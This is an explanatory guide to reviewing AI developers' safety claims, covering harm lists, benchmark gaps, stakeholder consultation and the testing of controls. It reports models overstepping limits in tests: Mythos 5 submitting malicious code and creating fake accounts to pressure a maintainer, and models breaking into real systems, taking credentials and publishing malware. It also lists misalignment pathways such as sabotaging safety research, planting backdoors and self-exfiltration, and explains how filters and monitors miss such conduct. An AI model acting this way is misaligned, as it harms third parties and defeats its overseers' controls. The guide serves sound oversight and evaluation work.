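Tracking a harm can delay a release. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Harms outside a framework have no threshold of this kind, though companies may still test for them. For example, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its standard pre-release tests would include emotional reliance on the chatbot. Anthropic reports cyber tests in its system cards, and all three companies prohibit uses such as fraud and harassment. A reviewer who finds a harm covered by another policy should ask whether a bad result under that policy could also stop a release.

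The row on manipulation shows how much depends on each company's judgement. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, then moved it to its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk partly explain why it moved persuasion. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow harm that people could in principle repair, such as growing dependence on an AI companion, is unlikely to qualify however many people it affects.

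Ordinary errors, such as a wrong dose in a medical summary, have no category of their own in any column. A developer can reply that the consequences of these errors are hard to assess before release because they depend on where a customer uses the model. That is a fair reason for the customer to do the assessment, but it leaves the developer's claim without support on this point. No one is clearly responsible for harms that arise when many systems interact. If shopping agents from five companies all react to one false rumour and buy up the stock of a medicine, each company may have tested its own agent and found no problem.

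Ziosi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2025 frameworks. Companies concentrated on what models can do and on tendencies such as sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They paid less systematic attention to a model's tools and access and to the setting in which people use it. Capability thresholds are also poorly suited to harms that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

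A harm category can keep its name while covering less. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give threat actors significant uplift, but judges that they don't meet the new threshold. A reviewer who checked only that "biological weapons" was still listed would miss the change.

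### What the tests look for

Even for a harm on the list, the tests may cover only its familiar forms. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, published in January 2026, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models. They recorded which risks each benchmark could detect, how it measured them, and how it linked its scores to real-world harm. They also sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk and whether people understand it.

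| Type of risk | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Verified risks that testers actively monitor | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Behaviour that testers expect but don't yet fully understand | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Documented problems that safety testers tend to overlook | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 |

The 170 benchmarks in the top row, 81% of the total, test for predefined risks, often with fixed prompts. The five in the third row cover topics that researchers have studied for years under other names, such as the extra harm AI systems do to vulnerable groups. The two benchmarks for unforeseen risks show that it is possible to test for them. One used a language model to write new tests, and the other ran several models together to test for behaviour such as herding, which doesn't arise when a model works alone.

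The measurements were also coarse. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks relied mainly or wholly on pass or fail rates, which count a rude reply and a lethal one equally if both fail. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Benchmark scores also leave out how often the dangerous situation arises. A chatbot that fails 2% of tests about self-harm would fail in 2 of every 100,000 conversations in an app where one conversation in a thousand raises the subject, and in 20 of every 100,000 in a companion app where one in a hundred does. The team likewise calculated that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

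The 81% figure is somewhat less damning than it looks. A benchmark has to stay fairly fixed so that people can compare models, which favours risks already described. Developers can look for surprises by other means, such as open-ended attacks by hired testers. The count also gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one every company uses. But if a safety claim rests mostly on benchmark scores, the study is good reason to ask what else the developer did to find harms it hadn't thought of.

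Records of past incidents can also help, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe. Ziosi and colleagues also list five open problems in identifying risks. Developers have to consider a model's access, settings and human users; allow for complex interactions that existing techniques capture badly; anticipate unprecedented events; judge controls that have no long record of use; and foresee consequences that emerge only after other companies have built the model into their products.

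The survey sorts the problems by type but, by design, offers no solutions. It classes the neglect of access, settings and users as a shortcoming in implementation, which suggests that companies could do much better with methods they already have. For the reliability of controls, it finds no scientific consensus to implement. A reviewer can reasonably be stricter about that neglect than about the reliability of controls.

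### "Threat modeling is sufficient"

A developer that wants to present its list as complete has to argue about harms it hasn't thought of. Anthropic attempts this in the part of its August report on misalignment, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". Threat modelling means working out in advance how harm could come about. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on LessWrong, explains where the claim fits. Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models into three parts, which in simplified form are:

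total harm = harm through eight listed pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

The eight pathways fall into four pairs. A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively sabotage it. It could help future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or run undetected on Anthropic's own. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

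Most of Anthropic's argument concerns the listed pathways. "Threat modeling is sufficient" is the claim that the middle term, harm through other pathways, is low. If that claim is wrong, good work on the rest of the argument gives limited reassurance. Suppose the listed pathways contribute one unit of risk, the unlisted ones three, and engineered misalignment none. Halving the risk from the listed pathways would then reduce the total only from 4 to 3.5.

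In the essay's paraphrase, Anthropic argues that it thought carefully, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of, and that it has strong grounds for expecting each to be unlikely or to be caught in time. The essay calls this argument unsatisfying. Those grounds concern the listed pathways, so they support the claim only if unlisted pathways are similar enough for the same controls to work. A general control such as monitoring may well work on both, but that needs its own evidence. The argument for sufficiency takes about two of the report's 186 pages, compared with about nine for the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. None of the four headings under "Limitations" mentions a missing pathway.

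The list has also changed. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) had nine pathways and a separate entry for "Other Pathways". The newer list of eight omits one of the nine, which concerned leaks. Anthropic may have had a good reason for dropping it, and a reviewer should ask what it was. The summary of a talk by Anthropic's Samuel Bowman, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), describes the nine as "representative". A representative list is a sample of the possible pathways, so the sufficiency claim requires that little risk lies outside it.

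Reviewers can check such a list against an incident. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that, during a test that July, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, so the incident doesn't refute a claim about catastrophes. But the target was neither an AI developer nor a government, and the behaviour doesn't fit neatly under any of the eight headings. According to the LessWrong essay, Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published the report.

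Stronger support could come from a second list that outsiders draw up without seeing the first. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have used it to estimate undiscovered bugs. If one team finds *a* pathways, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose outsiders found ten pathways and five matched Anthropic's eight. The estimated total would be 8 × 10 / 5 = 16. The two teams together would have found 13, so about three would remain unfound. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all pathways are equally easy to think of. People who have read the same papers tend to have the same blind spots, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate would still be more informative than a developer's report that it could think of nothing else.

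### The dispute over narrow scope

The main argument for a short list of harms is that it makes a serious review possible. The 2025 pilot addressed only misalignment, yet it took six months, used information from hundreds of people and filled about 60 pages. If Anthropic added medical errors, job losses and lonely users, it would have to write a far longer report or cover each harm in less depth. Catastrophes also deserve priority because nobody can correct them afterwards. A commenter on the LessWrong essay adds that misinformation and job losses don't depend on the abilities of unreleased models, so outsiders can study them without a developer's risk report. This argument is persuasive for job losses but weaker for distressed users of a companion app, because the company holds the conversations.

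This does not explain every omission. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes how much Anthropic disclosed but finds it odd that the core threat models leave out cyberattacks. Cyberattacks can be catastrophic, and an unreleased model may be better at them than any public one, so they meet both tests for inclusion.

Critics of narrow scope also worry that when others repeat a report's conclusion, customers may apply it to harms the report never assessed. Anthropic's "low" rating applies to misalignment in high-stakes settings. Axios specified "the most serious harms" in its article, but its headline referred only to "AI risks".

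A narrow review is useful if its verdict is always reported with its scope. Anthropic could write, for example, that "the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low; this rating does not cover criminal cyberattacks, wrong advice or harm to distressed users". The maker of a companion app built on one of Anthropic's models would then know that it still has to test for the harm its users are most likely to suffer.

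## Checking whose interests were represented

The people who would suffer the harms on a developer's list often had no part in writing it. Two companies could list the same harms and run the same tests, yet one might have asked only its paying customers how much risk was tolerable. The reviewer therefore needs to know who could be hurt, who benefits, who made the decisions, and how much these groups overlap.

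### Hansson's three roles

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sets out a three-step method for checking whose interests were represented. First, the analyst lists the people concerned and gives each one or more roles. The risk-exposed may suffer the harm, beneficiaries gain from the activity, and decision-makers determine whether and how it goes ahead. Next, the analyst looks for troubling combinations of roles. Finally, the analyst weighs risks against benefits for each person and considers how fairly both are distributed, which rights are at stake and who has power over whom. Hansson intends the method to supplement an ordinary risk analysis, which estimates the probability and severity of the harms.

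Since a person can have one, two or all three roles, there are seven possible combinations. A rock climber has all three, which raises no ethical problem. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to services that process cryptocurrency transactions in bulk to make them cheaper, and identified two combinations as ethically problematic. In the first, operators decide and benefit with little exposure, so they have a reason to take risks with other people's money. In the second, users are only exposed and cannot protect themselves. In 86% of the 129 projects studied, operators could change the software instantly, which left users no time to withdraw their money first.

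Suppose a housing association, a non-profit landlord, buys an AI assistant to take tenants' repair requests. The assistant asks a few questions and decides how soon to send someone. A tenant types "funny smell near the boiler", and the assistant books a routine visit in three weeks. If the smell is gas, an explosion could kill the tenant and the family upstairs, who can't use the service because they own their flat.

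| Party | Exposed? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants (users) | Yes | Yes, they can report repairs at any hour | No |
| Family upstairs (non-users) | Yes | Little or nothing | No |
| Housing association (customer) | Mainly to legal and financial loss | Yes, it needs fewer call handlers | Yes, on whether to use the assistant and what counts as urgent |
| Developer | Mainly to legal and financial loss | Yes, it earns fees | Yes, on the model and its updates |

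A survey of satisfied tenants would miss the family upstairs and the call handlers who lost their jobs. The association's row depends on who its members are, because if the board includes tenants from the building, some of its members have all three roles.

An earlier version of the method, by Hermansson and Hansson, has seven questions. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, use them to work out who should be responsible for the safety of a new type of nuclear plant. The analyst asks how far the exposed people benefit, whether the distribution of risks and benefits is fair, and whether compensation or redistribution could make it less unfair. The analyst also asks how far the exposed people decide on the risk themselves, whether they have all the relevant information, whether some of them cannot be informed or included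 (future generations are the standard example), and whether the decision-makers benefit from other people's exposure.

The family upstairs does badly on nearly all of these, but that doesn't settle whether the association may use the assistant. Even driving down a street puts the residents at some risk without their consent, and a ban on all such risks would make ordinary life impossible. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of a controversial kind of biological experiment, quotes Hansson's answer, which is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system that works to that person's advantage. The assistant might meet this condition if it catches gas leaks sooner than the old telephone line did, because the family would then be safer too. The association could also let owners report faults, and could send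 every mention of a smell straight to the gas emergency service.

The people making the decisions and the people at risk overlap more for the catastrophes in AI companies' risk reports, because the companies' own staff would be among the victims. But the decision-makers chose to take part, and they stand to gain far more from the model than most of the other people at risk.

### Ethical arguments inside a safety case

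Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, turned these ideas into a template that developers can fill in for a particular system. The template is structured like a safety case but has a broader conclusion, that using the system is ethically acceptable. They define this as meaning that the affected people "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". The template is based on four principles from medical ethics, supported by a fifth, transparency.

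| Principle | What the developer has to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doing good | Each group of supposed beneficiaries gains something specific | Data on how likely the gain is, consultation on how much it matters to them, monitoring after release |
| Avoiding harm | The hazards to each exposed group are under control | The kind, likelihood and severity of each hazard, monitoring after release |
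| Respect for autonomy | The system doesn't manipulate or deceive people, and they can consent to it and stop it | Consultation on what the system should take into account, information people need for consent, working controls |
| Justice | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fair across all groups | A table of each of the three by group, and the outcome of talks with those affected |
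| Transparency | People can understand the system and the decisions behind it | Design records, explanations suited to their readers |

The argument about justice uses Hansson's roles. No group may bear only risk, and exposed people who gain very little must get a larger benefit or compensation. If the developer can't meet these conditions, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that it shouldn't deploy the system. The developer then checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists from several fields and the affected people, or representatives they trust, adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise.

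Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robotaxi service. The parties might agree to it on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if pollution exceeds an agreed threshold. They might also require retraining for human taxi drivers. A reviewer can check these conditions by looking up the data and asking how many drivers were retrained.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts this ethical argument at the top of a larger safety case. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The ethical argument rests on an argument that the whole system is safe in its setting, which in turn rests on an argument about the AI model. For the ethical argument, the developer has to justify its trade-offs, for example between safety and privacy, and show that affected people or their representatives accept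 them. For the other two, it needs evidence about hazards, the place of use and the model's performance.

Evidence about the place of use often has to come from the people who work there. Habli and colleagues give the example of intensive care nurses, who under the standard procedure must wait for a written prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, a nurse may have to give the drug at once and get the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would prevent this, and a developer who had read only the written procedure wouldn't know there was a problem. Consulting nurses is therefore a way to find hazards as well as a matter of fairness.

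Neither template is easy to complete. Porter and colleagues say there are no settled ways to measure psychological harm or limits on autonomy, and Habli and colleagues find few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. A developer could also write "equitable" in every box. The check for groups that bear only risk is harder to answer falsely, because a reviewer can refute the answer by finding one omitted group. Both teams allow representatives to speak for affected people, and Habli and colleagues name regulators as an example. A reviewer should ask who chose the representatives and whether they ever spoke to the people they represent.

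### Who judges an answer to be safe

Much of the evidence in a safety claim consists of people's ratings of a model's answers, and these depend on who the raters are. Around 2023, most rating projects used three to five raters per conversation. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used far more and published over 2.5 million ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety.

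One part of the dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. For the other part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. The team recruited them to balance age and ethnic groups, then excluded 19 for poor-quality work. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the team counted their verdict as "unsafe". Just over 60% of the remaining raters' verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

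Disagreement among raters stayed high after the exclusions. Demographic characteristics mattered to different extents, and comparisons between groups depended on the statistic used. Latino raters agreed with each other most by one measure, and White raters did by two others. The team could not fully separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes and badly designed questions.

In-house safety experts also judged the 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, only the experts considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the majority did. Some of this gap may come from the voting rule, since a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters flagged would still count as safe.

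*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, includes the dataset's 990 conversations. In one of them, a user says they are fine and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One rater might find this considerate, while another might worry that the user isn't fine. If a developer replaces human raters with a model, the reviewer should ask how well it predicts each group's verdicts, because it could match the average verdict and still get a minority group's wrong. It also matters which user the judge considers, as Kempermann and colleagues found when their AI judge considered vulnerable users.

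Averages can hide such differences even when the raters include everyone. Suppose the housing association will launch its assistant if raters flag no more than 20% of its answers as unsafe. One rater in ten is a tenant with limited English, and these tenants flag 60% of the answers. The other raters flag 10%:

pooled rate = 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 6% + 9% = 15%

The assistant passes, although the rate among tenants with limited English is three times the limit. Even if they flagged every answer, the pooled rate would be only 19%. If they made up a quarter of the raters and each group's rate stayed the same, the pooled rate would be 22.5% and the assistant would fail. The result therefore depends on whom the association recruited as well as on the assistant.

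Reporting each group's rate separately would address this, but it requires enough raters from each group. If the association picks five at random from a large pool with the same mix, there is a 59% chance that none of them has limited English. If six of ten independent judgements from the group are flags, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 26% to 88%. A developer can recruit extra people from small groups, then weight the results if it also wants an overall figure.

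A high rate doesn't prove that the answers are dangerous. The tenants may have found "isolate the supply at the meter" hard to follow, which plainer wording would fix, or they may object to getting safety advice from a chatbot at all. A reviewer should therefore ask for the raters' reasons as well as their verdicts.

### Public values and specialist knowledge

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, raised the wider question of who sets the agenda. They observed that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They considered the dominant technical agenda inadequate and argued that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in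 *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that such an approach considers AI's risks within the broader social and technical systems that AI belongs to. For the repair assistant, those systems would include the staff who act on its bookings and the tenants who can't describe a smell in English.

Some people think this stretches the word "safety" too far. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana calls it absurd to confuse threats to human civilisation with the question of who appears in AI-generated pictures. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) instead argues for judging all work to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions. This dispute matters little to a reviewer as long as developers state which harms each claim covers. A developer can make separate claims about catastrophes and bias,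 with different evidence and different people consulted for each.

A more serious difficulty is that recognizing some hazards requires specialist knowledge, which public consultation can't supply. A panel of tenants can't tell whether a chatbot's answer about a virus contains the step a weapon-maker was missing, and showing them the answer could spread dangerous information. DICES offers weak, indirect support for this point. Experts flagged many conversations that most raters considered safe, but the same in-house experts also defined the raters' guidelines, and many of the conversations were about race, politics or gender rather than technical dangers.

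Specialists can best estimate what a model makes possible, but their expertise doesn't tell them how much risk other people should accept. A virologist can judge whether a model merely helps weapon-makers or can stand in for scarce experts, as Anthropic's newer threshold requires. Deciding which of these abilities should trigger stronger precautions depends partly on how much risk is tolerable, and the public has as much at stake in that decision as the virologist. The two questions are hard to separate in practice because specialists also influence which dangers anyone measures.

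### The record of consultation

A useful record of stakeholder engagement lists who took part, at what stage, what changed as a result and who could object. A reviewer learns almost nothing from a statement that a company "engaged with stakeholders". The entries below are invented examples for the repair assistant.

| Question | Uninformative entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | "A range of stakeholders" | Fourteen tenants, five of whom don't use the app; three flat owners; two gas engineers |
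| At what stage? | "Before launch" | In March, before the association signed the contract, and in June, with a working version |
| What changed? | "Feedback informed our approach" | Any mention of a smell now goes to the gas emergency service. The association refused to keep the telephone line open all night, because of the cost. |
| Who could object? | "We welcomed comments" | The tenants' panel could delay the launch by 60 days, and did so once |

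It matters when people were consulted, because those consulted in the last week can change little except the wording. Porter and colleagues want developers to involve affected people while the system is still a concept, to learn what it should take into account, and again before deployment, to learn what information those people need in order to consent. The record should also show which suggestions the company rejected. A company that adopted every suggestion may have asked only about things that didn't matter to it.

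The record should also name groups that the company didn't consult. In an account of a workshop, the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society says that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, which may have significant knowledge, but that their precise role is unsettled. Porter and colleagues ask whether to include the workers who label training data, the miners who dig up the minerals for computer chips, or people not yet born. No company can consult all of them, but it can explain why it limited consultation to the groups it chose.

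Even a full record may show only that people had a chance to inform the decision-maker, not that they had the power to change the outcome when the decision-maker disagreed. To check for that power, a reviewer can look for a point on which the two sides disagreed and see who prevailed. In the invented record, the tenants' panel can delay but not refuse, and the flat owners can do neither. Porter and colleagues' standard doesn't provide this power either. It requires that nobody could *reasonably* reject the system, and a developer might conclude this without giving anyone a chance to reject it. They therefore want strong representation of the most vulnerable groups, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop the richest party from dominating the talks. That person's independence and the reviewer's own also need checking.

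If every exposed group had a veto, one flat owner could block an assistant that makes the whole building safer, leaving the tenants with the slower telephone line. The power to delay, or to demand an independent decision, may be a better compromise when the risks are small or reversible. The argument for a veto is stronger when a group faces a grave risk and gains nothing.

Formal rights may be useless in practice. Some of the cryptocurrency services had a procedure that let users push a transaction through if the operator failed or blocked it, but Ishmaev and colleagues found that it was often impractical for ordinary users. They also note that a small group often makes the decisions in projects whose members nominally share control. A reviewer can ask whether anyone has used the right to object, how long it took and what it cost them.

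The right also has to bind whoever makes the decision. The tenants' panel can delay the association's launch, but it has no say if the developer replaces the model a month later. A contract that let the association keep the old version for 90 days would give the panel time to test the new one with a few messages about funny smells.

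## Checking which controls were tested

A tenants' panel that can delay a launch still needs to know whether the promised safeguards work. Developers' safety documents list many controls, and a reader can easily mistake the list for evidence that they work. For each risk, a reviewer identifies the control that should reduce it, looks for a test of that control, and then checks the settings under which the product runs.

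### From the risk to the running system

Suppose the housing association claims that its repair assistant is safe for tenants who report gas leaks. The control for that risk is the rule that sends any message that mentions a smell to the gas emergency service. A reviewer needs four separate findings about this control.

| Finding | Evidence for it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The rule itself in the software, not only in a policy | An engineer shows the reviewer the rule |
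| Somebody tested it | A record of the messages, date and version | Testers sent 500 messages about smells in June |
| It worked | A result that meets a requirement set beforehand | The rule forwarded 490 messages, and the association had required 485 |
| It is on wherever the claim applies | The settings for every route to the assistant | The rule is on in the app but off for text messages |

In the app, the rule misses 2% of smells. If a tenth of tenants report by text, where it misses all of them, the overall miss rate is:

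0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%

Halving the miss rate in the app would only reduce the total to 10.9%. Turning the rule on for text messages would reduce the total to 2%, if the rule works equally well there. The association's test report would show only the 2%, so the reviewer also has to ask for a list of routes.

At an AI company, the routes include the public app, the API that customers' software uses, contractors' rating platforms, staff access and test environments. A claim about the risk from a company's models, like the claims in Anthropic's risk reports, covers all of these routes, while a claim about the public app can leave out the rest.

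The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has published a procedure for controls against misuse. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, against which threat actors and under what assumptions. For example, a policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
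2. It lists its safeguards. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep threat actors out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time.
3. It documents evidence that they work. Third parties should gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because people keep finding new attacks.
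5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to.

UK AISI sees value in letting outsiders criticise the final justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also gives an example safety case to connect test results to a decision. The first step is especially useful to a reviewer because "robust" means little unless the threat actor is specified. A filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a well-funded group. The principles leave out security against theft of the model, which must be traced separately because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters.

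### What a control test should report

A claim that nobody broke a filter could rest on an afternoon of testing by two employees or three months of work by paid specialists. A useful report gives the attackers' skills, hours and number of attempts, and whether they could adapt to the system's answers. The rule of three, which estimates the highest plausible failure rate after a test with no failures, can't make up for missing details because it doesn't apply to attackers who search for a weakness.

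The report should also give two error rates. The miss rate is the share of dangerous requests that the control lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks or flags. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 20 are dangerous. A filter with a 5% miss rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate catches 19 of the 20 and flags about 1,000 harmless requests. Staff who check the flags will see more than fifty false alarms for every dangerous request, and may start dismissing flags too quickly.

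Anthropic had a related problem with monitors that look for flawed training environments, the tasks on which a model practises. It acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers dismissed some of the monitors' flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been.

False alarms annoy users too, which puts pressure on a company to loosen the filter. A commenter on *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), an essay by Zach Stein-Perlman of the blog AI Lab Watch, described asking Claude how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The answer stopped mid-sentence, and the commenter suspected that genetically engineered characters in the story had triggered a biology filter. If a company loosens a filter after such complaints, the old miss rate no longer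 applies, so a test report should identify the exact version and settings tested.

UK AISI reported the limits of one of its own monitors, which looks for models that cheat in tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated the miss rate from cases of cheating that people had found by hand. It presented its counts of cheating as lower bounds. The estimated miss rate could be too low if the cases that people find are also easy for a monitor to find.

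### Two filters that each miss 5%

Developers often use several controls so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose one filter reads the user's request, another reads the model's answer, and each misses 5% of dangerous requests. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two filters each miss 5% of dangerous requests and their failures are independent, the combined miss rate is 5% × 5% = 0.25%. If both filters miss the same requests, the combined rate is still 5%, because the second filter catches nothing that the first let through. Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, 25 get through in the first case and 500 in the second.

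Two filters are likely to miss some of the same requests if the same team built both or trained them on the same examples. For instance, both may be weak in a language that was rare in those examples. Testing each filter separately can't reveal this overlap, so the developer has to run both on the same requests. If 100 of 2,000 dangerous requests pass the first filter and 40 of those also pass the second, the combined miss rate is 2%, eight times what it would be if the filters failed independently. Attackers tend to increase the overlap because they keep only the requests that pass both filters.

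Controls can also fail together because they share a switch, as Anthropic discovered in 2026.

### Adequate if enabled

A developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that controls make the model safe even if it has that ability. Stein-Perlman observed that within about three months in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all switched to the second argument for biological risks. They now said their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, create biological weapons. Their safety claims therefore depended on filters that block dangerous answers and on security that stops extremists from stealing the model.

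Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their classifiers (automated filters that recognise harmful content) were fairly robust, though neither had a full safety case. He also wrote that Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and that xAI said it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

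Stein-Perlman considered Anthropic's claim of protection against organised cybercriminals adequate if true. But Anthropic's security standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the model. Stein-Perlman called this exclusion dubious because an outsider who hacks such an employee may gain the same access. Some companies' filters seemed adequate if enabled, but it was unclear whether they were always on.

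Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for users of its human feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026. On these platforms, contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web reported the details from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access without the classifiers, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking to make a weapon.

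A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so the traffic never reached the systems that might have raised an alarm. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

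Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. That is plausible, but the conclusion depends partly on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate this by adding known harmful examples to the transcripts and counting how many the model finds.

Stein-Perlman had found the evidence for the classifiers decent, but they were not running on a route that Anthropic's claim covered. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms in its February 2026 report. It now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, revised from the "very low" it originally published, and sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

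In April, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They could use that model for about two weeks without the biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the classifiers couldn't have detected misuse while they were off.

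### Told that there was no internet

Test environments need controls too, because developers often test their most capable models there with the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it actually had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

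Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The safeguards that come with released models were off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

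Isolation from the internet was therefore the main control, but it existed only in the prompt. Neither company had noticed the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't detected the intrusions either. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. For this reason, Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's routine monitoring would detect misbehaviour by its models.

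The review was also incomplete. Anthropic disclosed in a later assessment that its search had missed some transcripts, and therefore a fourth incident from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to verify the configuration before every evaluation, state which systems are in scope, and monitor runs as they happen. It also wants prompts to use instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the description becomes false and may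 lead the model to treat real systems as simulated, whereas the instruction still applies.

Anthropic also checked which of its controls would have caught the three main incidents:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably caught these behaviours |
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
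| New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The last monitor missed the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor therefore shared the model's error, and shared errors make a second filter less useful. The results are reassuring about the other controls, but three incidents can't establish a miss rate, and Anthropic developed some of the monitors after the incidents. A stronger test would use incidents that the monitors' designers hadn't seen.

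In other cases, the testers knew that the controls were off. UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the July test that led to the attack on a real software project, and the model's cyber safeguards were disabled. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI now requires test environments to prevent harm however a model behaves. It tightened its internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design before resuming most of its tests, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

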